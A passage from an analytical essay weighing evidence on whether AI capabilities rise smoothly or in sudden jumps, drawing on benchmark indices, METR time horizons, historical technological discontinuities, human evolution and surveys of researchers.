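| 3 | 60% | 90% | 56% |
| 4 | 80% | 90% | 73% |

The chance that a model learns the ability rises by the same amount with each increase in size. But a researcher who trains only one model of each size will probably see a jump somewhere, and could easily mistake the size where it appears for the smallest at which the ability is possible.

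When Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong marking with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst fragment of each answer, the models still fell into two groups, so strict scoring had not created the clusters. A model tended either to have learned the method or not, which counts against the strongest reading of Schaeffer's paper. The results also count against the idea that an ability appears suddenly at one large size, because some much smaller models had it.

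There was still a real threshold at a small number of layers. Models with one layer were perfect on numbers of the length they had trained on, but they never managed longer additions, however wide the experimenters made them. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers. This resembles the perceptron's failure on "exclusive or", except that adding a layer no longer requires a new idea.

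The same group reset part of a small language model, Qwen2.5, to random weights, then trained the whole model further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They used 80 random starts for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the mixture, most models scored near zero because they didn't give a valid answer to a multiple-choice question. At 10 per cent, the models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. Above 20 per cent, all the models did about as well as guessing or better. Learning the answer format affects every question at once, which would explain why the score on a whole multiple-choice test can jump. Such a jump would then be weak evidence of how quickly the model learned history or law.

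Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to see what changes. They used Pythia, a set of language models whose developers saved copies throughout training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. In one task, the model saw a list of numbers, then most of the same list again, and had to supply the next number. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. All the models with 160 or 410 million weights did, but at widely varying points in training, and the larger ones learned earlier on average.

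In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. Over the same interval, parts of the network that had spread their attention over the whole text began to focus on particular earlier items, such as the one to copy. Baherwani and colleagues imposed the later copy's attention patterns on 16 parts of the earlier copy. This gave the earlier copy most of the ability, which is good evidence that the attention patterns were what it had lacked.

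The training program made the same kind of small correction to the weights at every step, so small steps can produce sudden abilities even when the method and data stay the same. The models were tiny and the tasks simple, however, and nobody can afford to train a frontier model 200 times to see whether it behaves the same way.

A model can learn many skills suddenly and still improve smoothly overall. If it learns 10,000 small skills at 10,000 different moments, each one barely moves the average. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a similar hypothesis, that predicting text consists of many separate subtasks and larger networks learn more of them. Zhao's results fit this hypothesis reasonably well. Models trained from different random starts had nearly the same general training loss, but their MMLU scores fell into clusters.

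### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one figure for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the approach that Ho and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. The formula, from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the scores alone, without using release dates or computing power, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale. These are some of the leading models in Epoch AI's table:

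| Model | Released | Reasoning model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | No | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | No | 126.5 | 122.1 to 128.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Yes | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | No | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | 150.0 | Fixed |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Yes | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
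| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Yes | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. The best score has risen almost linearly since late 2024, by about 14 points a year. Each new leader usually scores only a few points higher than the last. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

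This is some of the best evidence that the overall performance of AI models rises smoothly. But the index would be slow to show a breakthrough. If a new principle let models do a task on which every earlier model had scored zero, scores might change on only one of the 41 benchmarks. The index also leaves out any ability that the benchmarks don't test. And the single scale fits some benchmarks badly because, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out, some are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

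In November 2026, Epoch AI published a report on moving the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified margins of error. These margins are wide compared with the differences between models' scores. Claude Fable 5 led the previous best model by 0.8 points, but each had an interval of about six points.

### Whether reasoning models explain the faster pace

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward. OpenAI did not release the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, until September 2024, so although reasoning models are the obvious explanation, they may not explain why the rise sped up in April.

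Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the next six months. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test can't establish the exact shape of the trend.

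The two lines could also explain the odd date. A single line with one bend cannot jump, so it has to steepen before the higher scores appear in order to fit them. In September 2024, o1-mini was about four points ahead of the best ordinary model. Reasoning models gained 14 points a year and ordinary ones 6, so the two trends, extended backwards, meet about six months earlier, in March 2024. Ho and colleagues warn that a single breakpoint is a simplification and that real accelerations may be more gradual.

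That can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary models sped up too. The best score among them rose 0.3 points in the almost one year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, then 11 points over the next year, to GPT-4.5. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* makes a similar objection about another measure of progress, on which several models without built-in reasoning also lie on the faster trend. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-4 was unusually good for its date and other laboratories spent a year catching up, which makes the period before April 2024 look slow. The estimates from before 2023 are also very uncertain, as Epoch AI says.

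DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison because DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3, which it had released less than a month before. V3 scores 133.1 on the index and R1 scores 139.7. Ordinary models improve by 6 points a year, so the extra training added a little over a year of progress. That is a large gain for a single change, but not a jump of many years.

The fourth measure in Epoch AI's test, based on the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder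 to check.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected an error that had raised the figures for recent models by up to a fifth.

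In that report, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the recent doubling time are closer to four months. This growth is smooth on a logarithmic scale, although it looks explosive on an ordinary graph.

The arithmetic of the ten-fragment answer suggests that such growth need not involve new abilities. If a model gets each step of a task right with probability *q*, it has an even chance of finishing a task of ln 0.5/ln *q* steps. That is 69 steps when *q* is 99 per cent, 138 when it is 99.5 and 693 when it is 99.9. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the model can handle. This calculation is too simple, because real models can correct some of their mistakes, but it shows how a machine could go from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take hours by becoming more reliable at what it already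 does.

METR's time-horizon estimates have very wide margins of error. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, with an interval from 6 to 98 hours, and METR later corrected the estimate to about 12 hours. The top of that original interval is four doublings above the bottom, or well over a year of progress at the recent rate, so a large jump could easily go unnoticed.

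METR also has too few long tasks. Globaia, a website that relays such measurements, gives the horizon as roughly 17 hours in April 2026, but METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. It would be hard to tell from the measurement whether models had stopped improving at that point or suddenly become much better. The tasks are also all in coding, and *METR time horizons now 10x/year* notes that laboratories concentrate disproportionately on coding.

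Globaia also cites a METR assessment of 5 November 2026, which estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has about doubled. METR cautions that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

### Sudden scores on single benchmarks

Scores on individual benchmarks rise much less steadily than the index. The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests that are manageable for people but hard for AI models. Each of its ARC-AGI-2 puzzles shows the model a few pairs of coloured grids. The model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Scores on these puzzles rose from 3.0 per cent in May 2025 to 92.5 per cent in July 2026.

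ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.50 per cent. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

Epoch AI's formula shows how steady progress can produce steps like these. An earlier ARC-AGI benchmark in its table has a slope of 0.21, while WeirdML has about the same difficulty and a slope of 0.08. If models gain a constant 14 points a year, their expected scores in five successive years are:

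| Benchmark | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | 0.3% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| WeirdML (slope 0.08) | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The same models seemed to improve suddenly on ARC-AGI, after two years of failure, but gradually on WeirdML. Scores probably rise steeply on a benchmark whose tasks are alike, because a model that can do one can then do most of the others.

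The recent ARC results are steeper than even this example. The best index score rose by about 15 points between May 2025 and July 2026, so ARC-AGI-2 would need a slope of about 0.39 to fit the formula. ARC-AGI-3 would need about 0.48, because GPT-6 Astra is only 12 index points above Claude Opus 4.6, which set the first score. A set of very similar puzzles could produce slopes this steep. But developers may have trained their models on puzzles of the same kind, or the models may have gained some ability that the index mostly misses. The scores alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

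Scores also depend on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. With no change to the weights, the second harness added 37 points, which is more than Claude Opus 5's entire score in July.

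### When a jump would indicate a new principle

A sudden jump in ability is better evidence of a conceptual breakthrough if it still appears when researchers change the scoring and repeat the training. The ability should also disappear when they remove the new method. Most importantly, the older method should fail to produce it, however much computing power they use.

Reasoning models do well on dependence, as DeepSeek's two models show. They do less well on the last requirement, that the older method would not have achieved the same result. GPT-4.5, an ordinary language model, scored about as high on the index as o1-mini had five months earlier, so the older method reached a similar level of general performance. Ordinary models might still never have solved particular hard problems in mathematics, but an average over 41 benchmarks can't show that.

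For ARC-AGI-3, the useful experiment would be to give the March 2026 models the better harness. If they still scored close to zero, the later models probably learned something new. If they did well, much of the improvement came from better record-keeping.

A long run of failures doesn't prove that a method can never succeed. Ordinary language models trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations did no better than chance at comparing the meanings of words, but a larger one did. Minsky and Papert could rule out success by a larger one-layer perceptron because they had a proof, but researchers have no comparable proof for most of the things current models can't do.

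## Other technologies and the evolution of the human brain

No one has proved what current methods can't do, so some researchers estimate the chance of a sudden jump from the history of other technologies. If large jumps are rare in ships, bridges and explosives, they are probably rare in AI too, unless AI differs in a relevant way. These researchers are using a reference class, a group of similar cases whose average serves as a first estimate. Insurers do the same when they base a new driver's premium on the accident records of other drivers of that age, then adjust it for what they know about that driver.

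AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, takes these two steps in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that matches people at most kinds of mental work. The group's first estimate is very low. It finds the arguments that AI is different unconvincing but does not rule them out.

### How AI Impacts measured a jump

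The low estimate drew on AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a historical study that the group had greatly expanded by 2020. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. According to the group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a cash bounty and searched Google for pictures of abrupt-looking graphs. They then looked for historical data and ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas.

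They measured each jump, or discontinuity, in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the machine is 95 years early. The group called a jump substantial at ten years and large at a hundred. A researcher also called a jump robust if they judged that it broke clearly from an established trend.

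They found 88 substantial jumps, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
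| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

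Few of these depended on a new principle. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example of one that did, since they followed soon after physicists discovered fission. The superconductor belonged to a family of ceramics that worked at temperatures physicists thought their theory ruled out, and the bridge's designer relied on a new and unconfirmed theory of how stiff a long deck has to be. But the Great Eastern, which ran at a loss for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. As far as Grace (2020) could tell in *Discontinuous progress in history*, this was mainly because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size would be good.

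The Atlantic flight shows how small gains can produce a sudden jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but no plane could set a speed record for crossing the ocean until its range reached about 1,600 miles. By then planes were around four times as fast as the best liners, so sixteen years of gradual improvement in planes raised the record in a single day. Flight airspeed, by contrast, shows only one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, in 1956. Armer's comparison of thinking machines with flying machines can therefore support either a smooth or a sudden arrival, depending on the measure.

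Some celebrated ideas produced no jump in performance. Penicillin left no visible break in the trend of American deaths from syphilis, apparently because an earlier drug already worked about as well, though it was terrible to take. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the previous trend, which was very short. So whether performance jumps or improves smoothly is weak evidence about whether somebody has found a new principle.

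### Explosives before and after 1945

Engineers rate an explosive by how many pounds of TNT would do the same job as one pound of it. By Grace's figures, chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the atomic bomb dropped on Nagasaki, rated about 4,500, even counting the weight of the whole bomb.

Going from 0.5 to 2 takes two doublings, so each doubling took about 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes a little over 11 doublings, or some 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses fuller data and gets about 7,000 years. If we assume instead that explosives improved by a fixed amount each year, the round figures give 3 million years. The exact number means very little, but the jump is large under any sensible choice of curve.

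The cost of the same explosive energy shows no such jump. These are the group's estimates in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to one ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with the cost of developing them | $111,000 |

The figures for conventional explosives include only the explosive material, so they make the older weapons look cheaper than they were. Even allowing for this, the first atomic bombs were not obviously cheaper. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that, per person killed, atomic bombs cost about as much as firebombing during the war and roughly a tenth as much by 1950.

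One explanation in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* is that people search hardest for improvements on the measures they care about most, and usually find many small ones. Armies cared more about cost than weight. If this is right, the overall usefulness of AI systems should rise more smoothly than their scores on any particular test. The sudden rises on single benchmarks while an overall index rose steadily fit that pattern.

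Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical reactions, and no refinement of TNT could have closed that gap. The American government spent about 1 per cent of a year's national output on the bomb, but that spending does not explain the jump in energy. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* points out that slower spending would not have produced a series of gradually better atomic bombs; there would have been none until a powerful one was built. Nuclear weapons are the best example in the study for people who expect a conceptual breakthrough.

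### How much the base rate can tell us

The average trend had a large, robust jump in about 0.1 per cent of years, which gives a chance of roughly 2 per cent over twenty years. But these jumps accounted for about 14 per cent of the trend's total progress. If human-level performance is equally likely to lie anywhere along the path, there is a 14 per cent chance that machines will pass it during a jump. The 14 per cent figure is the relevant one for the question of how machines will reach that level.

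Both numbers are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might have jumped. They describe their results as a loose upper bound. But they did not follow every trend through its full history, so they may have missed some jumps.

Whether progress appears as a jump also depends heavily on what is measured. Sixteen of the trends concerned features of products, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The first Atlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so it was a huge advance for a short greeting but no advance for a message of more than about 1,400 words, which would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the expected curve. Naval ships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and extending that acceleration would have made the Great Eastern 11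 to 13 years early instead of 400.

Measuring a jump in years of progress works badly for a field that moves quickly. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a ten-year jump would be 140 points, and GPT-6 Astra is only 17 points above GPT-5. A new model could change what machines can do more than any earlier model did and still fall far short of the ten-year threshold. Even AlphaGo passed that threshold on only one of two measures.

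The method also leaves out the cases that matter most to people who expect a breakthrough. It needs at least two earlier results to establish a trend, and AI Impacts excludes the moment when a measure first rises from zero. The first X-ray photograph of a living hand would not have counted, because there was no earlier record to beat. A conceptual breakthrough in the strict sense always starts from zero on the most direct measure, so the study can detect it only if it also disrupts an older trend, as fission did.

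Grace noticed that 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 ceramic and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She warns that this was a quick observation, but if the pattern holds up, it suggests that a jump is often the first sign of faster progress.

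### Inventors who arrived together

Sociologists had a different argument for gradual progress long before computers existed. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection, and four astronomers reported sunspots in 1611. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone only a few hours before Elisha Gray, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts.

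Ogburn concluded that an invention depends mainly on the stock of earlier inventions. Once people have boats and steam engines, somebody will very probably build a steamboat. A larger stock gives people more to combine, so inventions should come faster as they accumulate.

Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of examples shows only that simultaneous discovery is possible, so he looked for studies that count how often it happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5 per cent over a whole project. In structural biology, where researchers register nearly every protein they map, two teams had independently worked on the same protein in 2.9 per cent of cases. For American patents, the rate was about 0.02 per cent.

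If the chance that somebody else publishes an abandoned idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. The Cold War provides a rough check. Soviet and American mathematicians worked largely apart for decades. When contact resumed, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis found that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on a type of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

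But Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people already know will be important. That would include backpropagation, which at least four people worked out. So there is fairly good evidence that progress on big problems doesn't depend on any one person.

When several people make the same discovery independently, that tells us little about whether progress depends on one irreplaceable idea. If Newton had died young, mathematicians would still have had calculus from Leibniz, and it would have changed mathematics just as much, so a discovery can be inevitable and still be a conceptual breakthrough. Ogburn himself expected inventions to come in bursts, because a few, such as the steam engine, make many others possible.

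The economic historian Abbott Payson Usher tried to account for both gradual accumulation and sudden insight in invention. His *Technical Change and Capital Formation* (1955) distinguishes acts of insight from the small novelties that engineers produce continuously through skill. The New Atlantis' *The Most Useful Man Who Ever Lived* summarises his four steps: somebody notices an unmet need, sees what is missing from existing attempts, has a sudden insight, and then tests and refines it. According to *On Abbott P. Usher's Thoughts of Technological Invention* (2014), he called this process cumulative synthesis and rejected both the theory that inventions come from inspired genius and the theory that they follow mechanically from circumstances.

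The history of neural networks fits this sequence quite well. Minsky and Papert's proof showed what was missing, backpropagation supplied the insight, and refining it took decades. Usher's account explains how insight and patient work depend on each other, but not how much each contributes to the result, or whether the next machine needs one more insight or many.

### From apes to people

So far AI has been one technology among many. The main reason to treat it as an exception is that something like general intelligence has appeared before, in human evolution, with dramatic results. It allowed humans to travel to the moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites.

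The brains of humans and chimpanzees seem to differ much less than their achievements. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons by dissolving brain tissue and found about 86 billion in a human brain, roughly three times the estimate for a chimpanzee. In 2009 she described the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. This evidence suggests that a modest increase in scale, with no new kind of component, accompanied an enormous change in ability.

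Size can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, although nearly all are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and its cerebral cortex has far fewer than ours. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of modern people. Evolution also rewired neurons in ways that a count doesn't measure, and the ability to learn language may have needed such changes.

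Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson that natural selection had put fairly steady pressure on our ancestors' brains, and that later improvements had not taken vastly longer than earlier ones. Yet the practical power of those brains had grown explosively. He expected AI to go further because a machine, unlike our ancestors, could improve its own design. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that his nuclear comparison, part of the same argument, referred to the moment when an atomic pile becomes self-sustaining, an image Turing also used, rather than to the power of the bomb.

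Yudkowsky's argument supports fast change better than discontinuous change. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that many of his 2008 points also fit rapid but continuous progress. The fossil record is at least compatible with continuous change. Skull capacity in the human lineage rose from about 450 cubic centimetres three million years ago to around 900 in *Homo erectus* and about 1,350 today, with many sizes in between.

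Hanson gave most of the credit to culture. People can copy what others have learned and add to it, so useful methods accumulate over generations, which hardly happens among other apes. He saw this as a reason to expect future growth to come from many innovations spread across many minds rather than from one clever design. The timing fits his view, since human brains had reached roughly their modern size by about 300,000 years ago, but people lived by hunting and gathering until farming began about 12,000 years ago.

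An experiment from 2007 also points to culture. Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children and chimpanzees did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were far better at learning from a demonstration and working out what someone else intended. At that age, the human advantage seems to be mostly in learning from other people.

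This doesn't settle the argument in Hanson's favour, because something in the brain had to make culture possible. If a small change let our ancestors learn well enough for knowledge to accumulate, that change was a threshold, even though its effects took hundreds of thousands of years to appear. A machine might need far less time. But language models already learn from a large part of what people have written, so they may have gained much of the benefit of culture during pretraining, which would make a second jump of the same kind less likely.

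Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned the comparison with human evolution in 2018. He argued that evolution did not select chimpanzees for doing science or building technology, so it is no surprise that a few simple changes could make an ape far better at both. But AI developers deliberately work on whatever makes their systems useful, so they should find the easy improvements early, and a useless machine should not be one small change away from an extremely capable one.

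This reply is strong as long as developers are aiming at the ability that turns out to matter, but they have not always done so. GPT-3's skill at translation and arithmetic was a by-product of learning to predict text, much as human mathematics was a by-product of evolving to find food and get along with neighbours. Developers now test for a very wide range of abilities, which makes Christiano's argument stronger than it was in 2020, though it is still weakest for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

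### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Safety researchers have to assume that one of these views is right, because their tests on today's models are useful only if tomorrow's are not wholly different. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general AI capabilities will not make large jumps as long as inputs such as compute and research effort increase fairly gradually. They argue in their summary that AI progress has not looked discontinuous enough to make this assumption unsafe. It lets them plan for the abilities that might appear over the next several increases in scale and leave more powerful systems for later.

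They acknowledge that they would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem if they were wrong and developers went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete.

They also don't assume that progress will be slow. They find it plausible that AI systems will automate research, which would produce better AI systems and still more research, leaving people very little time to react. Suppose automated researchers achieved twenty years of progress in one year. AI Impacts' method would record a 19-year jump if progress were measured only at the end of that year, but no substantial jump if it were measured monthly, because each step would be less than two years ahead of the old trend. Shah and colleagues could call the whole year continuous if research effort had grown in step with the results.

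Their plan covers large models that learn by gradient descent, the usual way of correcting a network's weights. The steady record of recent years is relevant evidence within that approach, but much weaker evidence about a machine built on some other principle, the kind McCarthy was waiting for.

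## What researchers expect

Surveys of experts usually ask when machines will match people. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, also asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" was likely to produce artificial general intelligence. Of those who replied, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely", in line with McCarthy's view that extending existing methods will not be enough.

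### What the 76 per cent agreed on

AAAI (2025) received 475 responses to the survey as a whole, about a fifth of them from students. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly at universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, so probably few had trained the largest models. Respondents chose which topics to answer. A little over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 31 per cent answered those on robots and other machines with bodies. If the questions on general intelligence attracted a similar share, the 76 per cent figure is based on only 150 to 260 people.

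Even with only 150 answers, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so random error is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that people with strong opinions about general intelligence may have been more likely to pick the topic. AAAI warns about this kind of bias in its results on robots.

The question's wording is a bigger difficulty. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a verdict on large language models, but the question covered every current approach. That makes the answer more pessimistic than the article suggests in one respect, but less pessimistic in another, because the question asked only about "scaling up" those approaches. A researcher who expects fifty modest improvements to finish the job would say that scaling alone is unlikely to succeed, and so would one who is waiting for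 a discovery like nuclear fission. The 76 per cent therefore reject the larger-machines claim, but we can't tell how many of them expect a conceptual breakthrough.

AAAI's members also doubted that neural networks could match human intelligence by themselves. According to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, most thought it would also take a lot of symbolic AI, the older kind that works with explicit rules and logic. In the survey's questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent estimated that symbolic methods would have to make up at least half of the techniques in a system that reasons at a human level, while the other 38.2 per cent put the minimum at a quarter or less. It is hard to know what half of the techniques means, but these respondents wanted to combine two approaches that researchers already have, which sounds more like an incremental advance than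 a new principle.

Besides the survey, AAAI had a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists what they found missing: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning and a deeper grasp of the physical world. The criticism about long-term planning has held up worst, at least for software, where METR's measurements show models completing far longer tasks than they could in early 2025. The criticism about continual learning has held up better.

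Later panels have come to similar conclusions. CCC's *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), by a task force of American computing researchers, rejected the idea that only scaling remained to be done. This is not fully independent evidence, because the task force held some of its discussions at AAAI's own conference. In November 2026, a panel for Stanford's hundred-year study of AI also concluded that scaling was hitting limits (Constantin, 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). Yet the best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising steadily for two years. Both could be true if the recent gains came largely from improvements other than scaling, such as reasoning training.

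### What the best-known researchers think is missing

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates two questions that people often confuse: whether larger models will keep improving, and whether the improvements will ever amount to general intelligence. Most of the prominent sceptics could answer yes to the first and no to the second.

Researchers also disagree about how much of today's technology a machine that thinks like a human would keep. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* describes AI methods as a family tree and discusses how recent an ancestor the first general intelligence would share with a chatbot.

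Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, expects human-level AI to descend directly from today's models. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he says the field is "70 to 80%" of the way there and expects it to arrive within a couple of years, though with uneven abilities. He argues that better pretraining helps every later stage, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it tries ideas and learns from them. He also credits OpenAI's next model to about two years of research, so he is not relying on size alone. His percentage assumes that the last 20 or 30% will be like the rest, but steady progress can stop short of the goal, as in Dreyfus's example of climbing a tree to reach the moon.

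Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has bet that researchers will find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that general intelligence depends on such a discovery. The words he quotes don't show that, because Altman could expect a better design to turn up and still think the present one would reach general intelligence at greater expense.

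Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and worked on AlexNet, divides the recent past into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field is now back to research, "just with big computers". His reason is that the scale is already so large. The scaling law partly supports his view, since each further gain takes far more compute than the last, and nobody can keep making a billion-dollar computer a hundred times bigger.

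Marcus also lists Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among those who no longer believe in pure scaling. Marcus himself opposes that approach, which may affect how he describes other people's views, and a researcher can expect to need a few more ideas without considering language models a dead end.

Yann LeCun said in 2025, before he left Meta, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He thinks the first general intelligence may well use deep learning but won't be a language model, and he favours systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. Rich Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" many people read as an argument for scaling, also thinks language models lack something essential. He works on reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from the results of its actions rather than from what people have written.

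Some of these critics point out how little experience people need to learn. A reporter for Transformer had to log 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence in Florida. Somebody who hears or reads 50,000 words a day takes in about 365 million in twenty years, while GPT-3 trained on several hundred times as much text. This is good evidence that language models don't learn as people do, but much weaker evidence that they can't match people, because AlphaGo Zero also needed far more practice than any human player and still became stronger than all of them.

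Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who helped organise the AAAI report, has a more technical objection. He told Live Science that current methods all train large "feedforward circuits", in which signals pass once through a fixed series of layers. Such circuits represent some ideas clumsily. A connected chain of stones in Go, for example, can be any length. A short program with a loop can follow the chain to its end, but a circuit needs more layers for longer chains and may fail on one longer than any it has learned to handle. Russell thinks this kind of limitation explains why ordinary players can beat supposedly superhuman Go programs. But a language model that writes out its working does have a loop, because each fragment it produces becomes part of its next input. The strict form of the objection may therefore not apply to reasoning models, though they still have to learn when to use the loop.

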